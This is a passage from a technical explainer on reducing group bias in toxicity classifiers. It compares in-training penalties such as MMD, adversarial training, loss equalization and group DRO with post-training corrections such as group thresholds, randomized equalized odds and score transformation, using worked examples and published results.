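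For example, if l is 0.1, every harmless comment with an identity term scores 0.3 and every other harmless comment scores 0.2, then the similarity is 1 within each group and 0.37 between them. The penalty is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26. If training lowers the 0.3 scores to 0.22, the penalty drops to 0.08.

Prost and colleagues compared the two penalties on census records of about 40,000 people, using a small network that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. As they raised λ, the correlation penalty cut the gap in false positive rates between men and women from 14 percentage points to 2, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. The MMD penalty could cut the gap to below 1 point while keeping accuracy above 83%. λ can usefully be raised only so far, because the simplest way to make two distributions identical is to give every text the same score.

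They also tried both penalties on a classifier in a large, unidentified production system. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, at about the same overall performance. Neither test shows how well the method works on text, but *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) later reports smaller gaps on Civil Comments for a classifier built on Google's PaLM 2.

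### Training against a second model

Adversarial training targets the representation rather than the score. An encoder turns the text x into a representation h(x), and a classification layer c turns that into a score. A second network, the adversary, receives the same representation and predicts the group z. Training pursues two goals at once:

the adversary minimizes L(adv(h(x)), z)

the encoder and classification layer minimize L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), z)

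Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary's predictions get worse. Programmers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which shows how each weight should change, and the layer multiplies the gradient coming from the adversary by −λ before it reaches the encoder. A single step therefore adjusts the adversary's weights to improve its predictions of the group and the encoder's weights to make those predictions worse.

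*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether a representation still contains information about the group when the adversary does no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small network on 166,000 tweets to predict whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji, and used African American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for race. The two dialects were equally common, as were the two sentiments, and dialect was unrelated to sentiment. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary to predict the dialect from the representations.

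Without an adversary, the fresh classifier predicted dialect correctly 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, even though dialect did not help predict sentiment in these data. After 50 passes through the data with an adversary, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but the fresh classifier still reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% without the adversary to 64.7% with it.

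The likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary has to predict the group from a changing representation, while the fresh classifier trains on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had removed the dialect only from the training tweets, but fresh classifiers could recover it from those too. They also found that tweets whose dialect was consistently recognized contained rarer words than the others. A rare word appears in few training steps, so training may not remove its association with a dialect.

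Making the adversary larger or raising λ helped on some tasks but not on this one, and at λ = 5 the model stopped learning sentiment. Using five adversaries with different random starting weights lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes. With ten adversaries, the model never learned the task. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) also describes the technique as "hard to get right", because poor settings quickly make training diverge.

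Several adversaries may also end up learning the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that keeps them apart:

λ_diff · Σ ‖ h_iᵀ h_j ‖², summed over all pairs of different adversaries i and j

Here h_i holds the values that adversary i computes internally before it predicts the group. The penalty is zero when the internal values of every pair of adversaries are orthogonal, which roughly means that the adversaries use different clues. The experiment used the Moji tweets with the same 80/20 skew between dialect and sentiment as the reweighting experiments.

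| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Three adversaries kept apart | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 |

The gaps are in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Adding two adversaries helped little without the penalty that forced them to differ. With the penalty, results also varied less between runs. The standard deviation of the true positive gap fell from 3.8 points with one adversary to 1.8 with three.

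The higher accuracy is partly due to the balanced test data. Dialect helps predict sentiment in the skewed training data but not in the test data, so a model that ignores dialect does better on the test. On real tweets with the same skew as the training data, ignoring dialect would probably lower accuracy.

### Equalizing the loss across groups

A more direct approach is to penalize differences in how well the model fits each group. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, use this loss:

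L + λ Σ_y Σ_a | L(y, a) − L(y) |

L is the average cross-entropy over all texts in a batch, L(y) is the average over texts with label y, and L(y, a) is the average over texts with label y in group a. For example, the penalty compares the loss on harmless comments that contain an identity term with the loss on all harmless comments, and does the same for harmless comments without one.

Cross-entropy replaces the error rate here because training requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights, and the number of wrong decisions changes in jumps. For texts with label y, the cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Shen and colleagues treat this loss as an approximation of −log of the true positive rate, so equal losses should mean roughly equal true positive rates.

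The approximation can be poor. Suppose every harmless comment in one group scores 0.4, while in another group 80% of harmless comments score 0.05 and 20% score 0.9. Both groups have an average loss of about 0.5. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags none of the first group's harmless comments and 20% of the second's.

With two groups, the penalty amounts to reweighting that changes as the model learns. The average loss for a combination of label and group is normally weighted by its share of the batch, m/N. The penalty raises this weight to m/N + λ for whichever group the model currently fits worse and lowers it to m/N − λ for the other. In the invented example, toxic comments with an identity term make up 5% of the data, and the classifier catches more of them than of other toxic comments. If their loss is also lower, a λ of 0.1 gives them a weight of −0.05, and training then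 makes the model worse at recognizing them until the two groups' losses are equal.

Shen and colleagues tested the two halves of the mechanism separately on Bias in Bios. When they only raised the weight of the worse-fitted group, the gap between men and women fell from 16.7 to 9.0 points, with an accuracy of 80.0%. When they only lowered the weight of the better-fitted group, the gap widened to 19.2 points and accuracy fell to 76.7%.

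A variant of the method compares every L(y, a) with the overall loss L, which evens out the loss across occupations as well as genders. Two other in-processing methods served as comparisons. FairBatch changes how often each combination of group and label appears in the training batches, according to the model's current gaps. Constrained optimization requires the solution to satisfy equal opportunity.

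| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Bias in Bios accuracy | Bias in Bios gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.1% | 40.2 | 82.2% | 16.7 |
| Losses equalized within each class | 75.0% | 10.8 | 81.5% | 12.8 |
| Losses equalized across classes too | 75.2% | 11.5 | 81.7% | 12.7 |
| FairBatch | 75.8% | 15.4 | 81.8% | 10.8 |
| Constrained optimization | 75.2% | 15.9 | Did not converge | – |

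The gap is again the root mean square over all classes, so on Moji it combines the gaps for happy and sad tweets. Loss equalization did best on the two sentiments, and FairBatch did best on the 28 occupations, many of which are rare. Loss equalization still worked with 1,000 training tweets or fewer, but FairBatch could not produce a usable model.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimization replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

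minimize, over all models, max_g L(g)

The groups are usually combinations of an attribute and a label, such as harmless comments with an identity term. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group. At every step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and uses them to update the model. A group with high losses gains influence until the model fits it better. One pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

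Unlike loss equalization, this objective cannot be improved by making a well-served group worse off, but it does not guarantee equal error rates. In the invented example, the classifier makes most errors on two kinds of comment. It wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments with an identity term and misses 20% of toxic comments without one. Training would probably concentrate on both kinds, and the two groups' false positive rates could still differ at the end.

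Sagawa and colleagues found that the method fails if training runs too long. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. Minimizing the largest loss then no longer favors a fair model over a biased one.

Their text experiment used BERT and 206,175 pairs of sentences from MultiNLI. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so models tend to treat these words as evidence of a contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues formed six groups from the three labels and the presence or absence of negation. When they trained to convergence, accuracy on the worst group was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with the worst-group objective. Stopping early changed the picture:

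| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| All groups sampled equally often | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Worst-group training | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling, a pre-processing method, fixes the weights in advance, and in this test it overemphasized a rare group at the expense of others. The problem has the same form as a toxicity model's reliance on the word "gay", although the groups here are not groups of people. In a test on celebrity photographs, where the groups involved gender, worst-group accuracy at recognizing hair colour rose from 47.8% to 88.9%. Other researchers have developed versions that work without group labels.

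### Penalizing changes after a swap

Counterfactual logit pairing, proposed by Garg and colleagues, uses the same swaps as counterfactual data augmentation, but penalizes any difference between the model's outputs for the two versions of a text:

Σ loss(f(x), y) + λ Σ | g(x) − g(x′) |

The variant x′ is a copy of x in which random identity terms replace the original ones, and g is the model's output before σ turns it into a score. For the sentences about gay and straight people, which score 0.98 and 0.02, the values of g differ by 7.8. The penalty doesn't use human labels, so it applies even when the model classifies both versions correctly.

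Garg and colleagues trained small networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms. They then measured how much the scores of short, harmless comments from another forum changed when one identity term was swapped for another. The average change was 0.140 without correction and 0.127 with swapped copies in the training data. Logit pairing reduced it to 0.071 with λ = 0.05, to 0.007 with λ = 1 and to 0.002 with λ = 5. The AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 throughout.

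They also tried replacing every identity term with the same placeholder, so that sentences differing only in those terms get the same score. That model gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a toxicity score of 0.61, because the placeholder inherited the toxic associations of the words it replaced. Logit pairing with λ = 5 gave both sentences 0.14.

The improvement barely extended to terms that were not on the list. For 15 held-out terms, the average change after a swap fell only from 0.091 to 0.084 with λ = 1. A developer therefore has to list every term that matters.

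The penalty also made the model miss more toxic comments. With λ = 5, it misclassified 83 comments with identity terms that the uncorrected model had classified correctly. In 27 of them, the insult depended on the particular group, so swapping the identity term would have changed the correct label. With λ = 1, the average gap between groups in false positive rates fell from 8.4 to 3.9 points, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 8.2 to 10.4.

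Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not prevent this, because the model learned nearly identical representations for the identity terms and used the same representations in toxic comments. The trade-off is easier to justify on a website that deletes flagged comments automatically than on one where moderators check them first.

### Penalizing the importance of identity terms

Another kind of penalty acts on the reasons for a decision. An explanation method estimates how much each word contributes to a score, and training then reduces the contribution of words such as "Muslim". Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, measure the importance φ(w) of a word w as the average drop in the score when they mask the word, taken over many versions of the text in which they also mask random neighbouring words. The loss is

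L + λ Σ_w | ŷ − y | · φ(w)²

where ŷ is the model's prediction and the sum runs over a list of words. Squaring φ(w) means that the penalty also applies when a word lowers the score. The factor |ŷ − y| concentrates the correction on texts that the model gets wrong. Toxic comments that it flags correctly, but only because they name a group, therefore remain largely uncorrected.

Earlier methods of this kind used a fixed list of identity terms. Cai and colleagues object that hand-written lists omit words the model misuses and include others it hardly relies on. Suppressing a word can also affect words with similar meanings, so a list that is too long may harm the classifier.

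Their alternative finds the words during training. Calculating the importance of every word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands would take far too long, so the program first calculates a quicker substitute, the share of texts containing each word that the model flags wrongly. In the invented example, this share is 10% for comments with an identity term (100 of 1,000) and 4.5% for the rest. The program then calculates importance only for the words whose share is above a chosen cut-off, which make up about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

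Training starts without the penalty while the list grows, then adds the penalty, and finally removes it. The last phase lets the model recover accuracy, but some of the bias may return. Cai and colleagues report that the automatic list covered much of the manual one and led to a good balance of accuracy and fairness. The method still identifies only single words, so it is unlikely to do much about dialect, which affects almost every word in a text.

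### Does hiding the group make decisions fairer?

Adversarial training is based on the assumption that a classifier cannot treat groups differently if it cannot tell them apart. This is true in the extreme case where nothing in the representation depends on the group. The scores then cannot depend on the group either, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity. Elazar and Goldberg prove that with balanced data like theirs, it also satisfies equalized odds.

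When the groups have different rates of toxicity, perfect hiding conflicts with equal error rates. In the invented example, 50% of comments with an identity term are toxic, compared with 10% of the rest. Perfect hiding makes a classifier flag both groups at the same rate, and it can then have equal error rates only if it flags toxic and harmless comments equally often, which makes it useless. Hiding may also fail on new data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it and every possible distribution of the data.

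In practice, training removes only part of the group information, and the amount left is a poor guide to the decisions. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so a faint trace of group information in a heavily weighted number can affect the score more than a strong trace in a number with a weight near zero. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the diverse adversaries reduced the gap in true positive rates from 31.8 to 8.4 points, yet a simple classifier could still recover the dialect from 84.5% of the representations, down from 85.6%. Nullspace projection, which repeatedly finds the direction that best separates the groups and deletes it, lowered recovery to 66.6% but left a gap of 25.1 points.

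Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, examined the question across seven correction methods. Their own contrastive method moves texts with the same label closer together in the representation while mixing the groups. Another method gave the model the group label as an input instead of hiding it, and combined this with balanced training. For each method, they trained a new network to recover the group.

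| Method | Moji gap | Moji group recovered | Bias in Bios gap | Bias in Bios group recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Diverse adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Loss equalization | 9.9 | 85.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Group label as input | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |
| Contrastive method | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |

On Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies, the method that hid gender best had a slightly larger gap than the uncorrected model, while the model that received gender as an input had one of the smallest gaps. The correlation between how well a model hid the group and how fair its decisions were was 0.07 on Moji and −0.22 on Bias in Bios.

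These coefficients are less precise than they look. Shen and colleagues calculated them from 20,000 simulated points for each of five families of methods, but the points came from distributions fitted to only five runs per method. One of the families was designed to use group membership openly. The table is stronger evidence because it contains clear cases where the gap was small although the method hid nothing about the group, and others where a method hid the group better without reducing the gap.

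Research on language models before fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that bias in their representations did not necessarily correlate with bias in applications. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that a model's associations between groups and loaded words can be independent of how well it performs for each group. A developer who wants equal error rates across groups therefore has to measure them directly.

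Hiding the group may still be worthwhile for privacy if outsiders could obtain the representations and infer an author's race from them. But a recovery rate of 54.2% is only a lower bound, because a better network might identify race more often.

### The cost of an extra setting

No formula gives the right λ, so the developer has to train the model with several values and compare the results on validation data with group labels. Results also vary with the random starting weights, so each value may need several runs. Prost and colleagues used twenty. The developer also has to tune the kernel length l for MinDiff, and λ_diff and the number of adversaries for diverse adversaries.

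Results for diverse adversaries on Moji show how much such choices can matter. The gap, measured as a root mean square over both sentiments, was about 18 points in the original experiment by Han and colleagues. It was 30.6 points in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, which notes that a larger tuning budget later gave better results, and 9.6 points in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*. All three studies used the same kind of tweets, the same skew and the same frozen DeepMoji network, but they chose their settings by different rules. Han and colleagues picked the model with the best accuracy, the second study looked for less bias at close to the best accuracy, and the third weighted accuracy and fairness equally. A developer who copies the method without a similar search could get a gap anywhere in that range.

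## How does adjusting decisions after training reduce bias?

To correct a finished classifier's decisions, the developer first measures its error rates for each group on a validation set, which needs both human labels and group labels. The correction often takes only seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer. Many methods need only the classifier's scores, so they also work with closed language models, which *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) studies.

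### A separate threshold for each group

In the invented example, the classifier flags every comment that scores above 0.5. It wrongly flags 20% of the harmless comments with an identity term, but only 5% of the other harmless comments. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8 for comments with an identity term and leaves it at 0.5 for the rest, the false positive rate for comments with an identity term falls to 5%, the same as for the others, and the classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

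The share of toxic comments it catches in this group also falls, from 90% to 65%. The website removes 75 fewer harmless comments but misses 175 toxic ones, up from 50.

The new threshold has the same effect as subtracting 1.39 from g(x), the number behind the score, for every comment with an identity term. It therefore works well if the classifier's scores for a group are all too high by about the same amount, which a skewed training set tends to cause. It doesn't make the classifier better at telling toxic comments about the group from harmless ones.

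The developer ranks the group's harmless validation comments by score and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. With 500 such comments, 25 lie above the threshold. With only 50, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores, so the false positive rate on new comments could be quite different from 5%.

A developer may also prefer to accept a small gap. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives an algorithm for demographic parity in which all the group thresholds depend on a single number t. The developer sets a tolerance δ, and the algorithm chooses the t closest to zero for which the estimated gap is no larger than δ. The number of estimates grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, and the developer can try another δ without retraining.

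A related method changes decisions only where the classifier is unsure. As *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it, the developer chooses two limits, α and β:

Ŷ = 1 if f(x) > β

Ŷ = 0 if f(x) < α

Ŷ = h(f(x), A) if α ≤ f(x) ≤ β

The rule h can depend on the group A. If α is 0.5, β is 0.8, and h passes comments with an identity term and flags the others, the result is the same as with the two thresholds above. But h can also be a different rule, such as one that gives similar texts the same decision.

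Both methods need the group label of every new text, but comments often mention several groups. In the Civil Comments test data that Baldini and colleagues used, 40% of the comments about men were also about women, so a developer who set a threshold for each group would need a rule for comments about both. Abusive commenters could also add an identity term to get the higher threshold, although the term might also raise their score. If the label is for the author's group, the law may not allow the website to use it.

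In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) found that group thresholds did almost nothing to reduce bias. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. Its error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for comments about white people than for comments that mentioned no group. Choosing thresholds to minimize such gaps on validation data reduced the difference only to 19.7 points. For comments about Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points.

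Surana's explanation is that most harmless comments score close to zero while a few score extremely high, so no threshold can separate those few from toxic comments. This model's scores don't fit that explanation well, because only 0.5% of harmless comments about white people or Muslims scored above 0.9. Surana found many more such comments in two models corrected for bias during training.

A more likely reason is the choice of measure. Surana tried to equalize the total error rate, which counts false flags and misses together, and a higher threshold reduces false flags but increases misses. A toxic comment about white people scored higher than a harmless one only 76% of the time, compared with 94% for comments in general, so every threshold would have left many errors. The groups were also small, and the change for Muslims corresponds to about five of 247 comments. The experiment therefore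 provides little evidence about false positive rates, which group thresholds can equalize directly.

A website can also leave uncertain cases to its moderators. When Surana withheld the 30% of decisions in which the model was least confident, the overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gap for comments about white people shrank only to 11.4 points, because the model had been confident about many of its mistakes.

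### Equalizing both error rates by chance

With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier catches 65% of toxic comments with an identity term and 80% of those without one. Equal opportunity permits this difference, but equalized odds does not.

Thresholds alone often cannot satisfy equalized odds. Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate, and the pairs from all possible thresholds form the group's ROC curve. Changing the group's threshold can only select a different point on that curve. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.7 gives comments with an identity term a false positive rate of 8% and a true positive rate of 75%. The other comments have rates of 5% and 80%. If the developer lowered the threshold for the other comments until their false positive rate reached 8%, their true positive rate would still be at least 80%, so no threshold can give them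 rates of 8% and 75%.

Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. Suppose the website keeps a share k of the classifier's decisions about comments without an identity term, replaces a share f with a flag regardless of the score, and replaces the rest with a pass. To match the first group's rates, k and f must satisfy two equations:

0.05k + f = 0.08

0.80k + f = 0.75

Subtracting the first from the second gives k = 0.67/0.75, or about 89.3%, so f is about 3.5%, which leaves about 7.1% for the passes. The table compares this solution with the simpler ones.

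| Rule | Harmless with term, flagged | Toxic with term, missed | Other harmless, flagged | Other toxic, missed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 for all | 100 | 50 | 405 | 180 | 9,265 |
| Threshold 0.8 for identity terms | 25 | 175 | 405 | 180 | 9,215 |
| Threshold 0.7 for identity terms | 40 | 125 | 405 | 180 | 9,250 |
| The same, with randomized decisions for the others | 40 | 125 | 648 | 225 | 8,962 |

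Among comments without an identity term, false flags rise from 405 to 648 and correct flags fall from 720 to 675. About 272 harmless comments that the classifier had passed are now removed at random.

If the scores are available, the website can limit the randomness to uncertain cases. It sets two thresholds for a group, flags everything above the higher one, passes everything below the lower one, and uses a weighted coin flip for everything in between. Mixing two thresholds can produce any pair of true and false positive rates on a straight line between two points of the ROC curve, and so any pair beneath the curve that is better than guessing. For equalized odds, the developer needs a pair that is in this area for every group. The best such pairs lie on the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group on which the model performs worst limits the result for every group.

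*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) raises two objections to the coin flip. The chance of being flagged jumps at each threshold, so two people with nearly identical scores can face very different odds. The odds also differ between groups, and a person in one group cannot get those offered to another. Equal opportunity avoids both problems because it requires matching only one rate, so a fixed threshold for each group is enough as long as the scores vary smoothly.

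### Equality by making one group worse off

In the invented example, raising the threshold to 0.7 for comments with an identity term narrows the gaps between the groups from 15 and 10 percentage points to 3 and 5. Randomizing some decisions then closes the remaining gaps, but it does this by adding 288 errors on comments without an identity term, without improving the decisions on comments with one.

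In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" and argue that it is rarely justified. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can reduce the gap by classifying more borderline Black patients as high-risk, though some of them will have unnecessary scans. Once doing more of this would reduce accuracy too much, the hospital can close the rest of the gap by classifying some white patients as low-risk. That last step would leave more white patients untreated without helping any Black patients.

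Mittelstadt and his co-authors trace the problem to the way developers choose between models. Developers usually look for the highest accuracy at a given level of equality. Accuracy falls least when they change the decisions the classifier is least sure about, and both groups have some of these. Improving one group's rate and worsening the other's until they meet therefore sacrifices the least accuracy. When the researchers ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits on tabular data, they saw this pattern with in-processing and pre-processing too. Reporting only the gap between groups hides the pattern, so developers should report each group's rates separately.

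Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that fairness rules can reduce a lender's profit. They applied several rules to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, imagining a lender that profits only if at least 82% of borrowers at a given score avoid default. One threshold for all races gave the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity gave 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. They write that under equalized odds, the classifier has to treat everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". Lending also became more cautious, which made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of every race to get a loan.

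They defend the rule because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the minority to the lender. A lender that only maximizes profit may not bother to predict accurately for a small minority, so members who would repay go without loans. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for that minority lower the lender's profit from every group, so it has a reason to collect better data. They advise using their correction only when better data and features are no longer an option.

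This defence is weaker for a website that moderates comments. The lender loses profit when it makes errors, but much of the burden of a random flag falls on the person whose harmless comment disappears. The website has a comparable incentive only if enough users complain or leave.

Someone who values equality for its own sake can reply that levelling down improves things in at least one respect. Mittelstadt and his co-authors answer that this would also count in favour of abolishing public housing to distribute it equally. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they would accept levelling down only if it had a further benefit, such as preventing stigma, that outweighed the harm. Anyone who randomizes decisions on a website would have to show such a benefit.

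Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose instead setting minimum standards that every group must meet. In the invented example, a website could require that the classifier flag no more than 8% of harmless comments and catch at least 75% of toxic ones in each group. With the threshold of 0.7 for comments with an identity term, the classifier meets both standards for that group. It already meets them for the other comments, so the website doesn't need to randomize any decisions. The groups' rates still differ, however, and the website has to justify the standards it chose.

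### Transforming the scores

The method of Hardt and colleagues aims for exact equality, whatever it costs in accuracy. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, let the developer choose how much inequality to allow. Their Fair Score Transformer replaces each original score r with a new score r′ that stays as close to it as possible, in the sense that it minimizes the average cross-entropy, with r in place of the human label, while meeting this condition for every group a and label y:

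| mean r′ of texts with label y in group a − mean r′ of all texts with label y | ≤ ε

A small ε forces the groups' average scores close together, and a large one leaves the scores as they were. The solution is a formula:

r′ = [1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)] / (2μ)

A positive μ lowers the score, a negative μ raises it, and the change shrinks to zero as μ approaches zero. Scores in the middle of the range move most. With μ = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.48, while 0.9 becomes 0.83 and 0.1 becomes 0.07.

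The value of μ depends on the text's group and its original score. The method runs quickly because it has to fit only two numbers per group to determine μ. If a new text's group is unknown, a second classifier can estimate the probability of each group from the text, and the method then uses those probabilities to compute μ.

Like the early version of MinDiff, this condition only brings average scores together, so it doesn't guarantee equal error rates. The developer has to choose a threshold after the transformation and check the resulting decisions. Wei and his co-authors compared the method with ten others on tables of personal data. It usually matched or beat the best of those methods when the researchers evaluated the scores, and was competitive when they evaluated the decisions.

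### Fourteen language models and two datasets

Baldini and colleagues applied both methods to toxicity detection. They fine-tuned 14 language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on two datasets. Civil Comments has 1.4 million training comments, and HateXplain has about 15,000 training posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They compared texts that mention religion, race or gender with texts that do not, counting sexual orientation under gender. They measured bias as the gap between the two groups of texts in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever was larger.

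Before any correction, the models differed more in bias than in accuracy. The most biased model's gap was about 10 percentage points larger than the least biased model's on Civil Comments, and about 15 points larger on HateXplain. Model size explained little of this. The correlation between size and gap was −0.36 on Civil Comments and −0.19 on HateXplain, so larger models were slightly less biased on average, but size accounted for only about 13% and 4% of the variation. The models also differed in architecture and training text, so even these weak correlations may not be due to size.

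Chance had a large effect on how biased a model was. Fine-tuning starts from random values in the final layers and goes through the training texts in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Baldini and colleagues trained each model with 11 seeds. For DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, the gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of toxic texts and the share of harmless texts that the model classifies correctly. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have ended up with one of the least or most biased models in the study.

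On Civil Comments, the seed changed the gap by up to 0.05. HateXplain's small size probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets. It offers less text to learn from, and its test set has only 468 posts that mention religion, so a few dozen different decisions can change the gap considerably. Researchers who train one model with a correction and one without could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the correction. A developer could also use the variation by training several copies and keeping the one with the smallest gap on validation data, if there is enough of that data to distinguish the copies reliably.

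More training data also narrowed the gap on Civil Comments. The gap generally kept shrinking after accuracy had stopped improving, so a developer who stops collecting data once accuracy levels off may miss a further reduction in bias. This pattern did not appear on HateXplain.

For post-processing, Baldini and colleagues fitted the Fair Score Transformer on one part of their validation data and tested combinations of ε and the threshold on another. They first had to speed up the original program, which took hours or failed to finish on Civil Comments. The new version took one or two minutes. The next table shows the gaps for BERT on Civil Comments.

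| Texts that mention | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Any race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| White people | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Gender or sexual orientation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Women | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Men | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Baldini and colleagues report their best result for religion, where bias fell by at least 50% in relative terms and accuracy fell by 2%. Bias for race hardly changed. They had fitted the correction only to the broad groups, and it did not help every subgroup. The gap for gender and sexual orientation as a whole fell by half, but the gap for LGBT people stayed at 0.15, which a developer who checked only the broad category would have missed.

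The method of Hardt and colleagues also reduced the gaps substantially but lowered accuracy somewhat. On HateXplain, balanced accuracy fell by more than six points in some cases. The method gives only one solution for each model, so a developer who finds the loss too large cannot choose a smaller correction.

The Fair Score Transformer was less effective on HateXplain than on Civil Comments, and some improvements on the validation data disappeared on the test data. Baldini and colleagues also tried moving the single threshold that applies to all texts. This changes error rates by different amounts for different groups, so it can narrow the gap between them by chance. It gave some useful results on Civil Comments but none on HateXplain.

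### Learning a correction from the text

Group thresholds treat all texts in a group with the same score alike. A more flexible correction can use the whole text, and then it no longer needs a group label when the decision is made. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, add a learned term T(x) to the output of the finished model:

g_fair(x) = g(x) + T(x)

If a comment has a score of 0.6 and T(x) is −0.5, for example, its new score is 0.48. Training leaves g alone and chooses T to minimize

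average difference between g_fair and g + λ × penalty

The first term measures the difference between the corrected model's predictions and the original's, so T changes only as much as the penalty requires. The penalty can come from any in-processing method that adds one to its loss. In MinDiff, for instance, it is the distance between the groups' scores on harmless texts. Only the penalty needs texts with group labels. The first term needs no human labels, so a developer can calculate it on any text of the same kind.

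Ţifrea and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, this procedure has the same solution as training the whole model with the penalty. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the results were similar in their experiments with them, even when T was only a weighted sum of the input features. On census records, training models with MinDiff across a range of λ values took 85 minutes. The learned correction took 12 minutes, including training the original model.

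Learning the correction separately from the original model also helped when few records had group labels. In that case, MinDiff tended to fit its penalty too closely to those records, and steps to prevent this made its predictions worse. The learned correction reached similarly small gaps with fewer errors, because the original model had already learned its task from all the data.

The correction still uses information about the group, drawn from the other features. On the census records, T was correlated with gender and with features that help predict income, such as marital status. A website would therefore not have to label each comment by dialect, but if the correction had learned to detect dialect, the website might still be treating writers differently because of it.

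The main experiments used tables of personal data with a modest number of features per person. For text, T would need a numerical input, such as the representation from the finished model or from a smaller one. How well a simple correction works would then depend on what that representation contains.

### Editing the representation

Iterative nullspace projection works on the representation inside a finished model. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, first train a classifier in the usual way and then freeze everything except its final layer. Next they train a simple linear classifier to predict the group from the representation h. This classifier relies on a weighted sum w · h, and the method removes the part of h that affects the sum:

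h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

For example, if h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is 2. The formula turns h into (0.8, −0.6), for which the sum is 0. The linear classifier now gets a sum of 0 for every text, so its predictions are no better than guessing.

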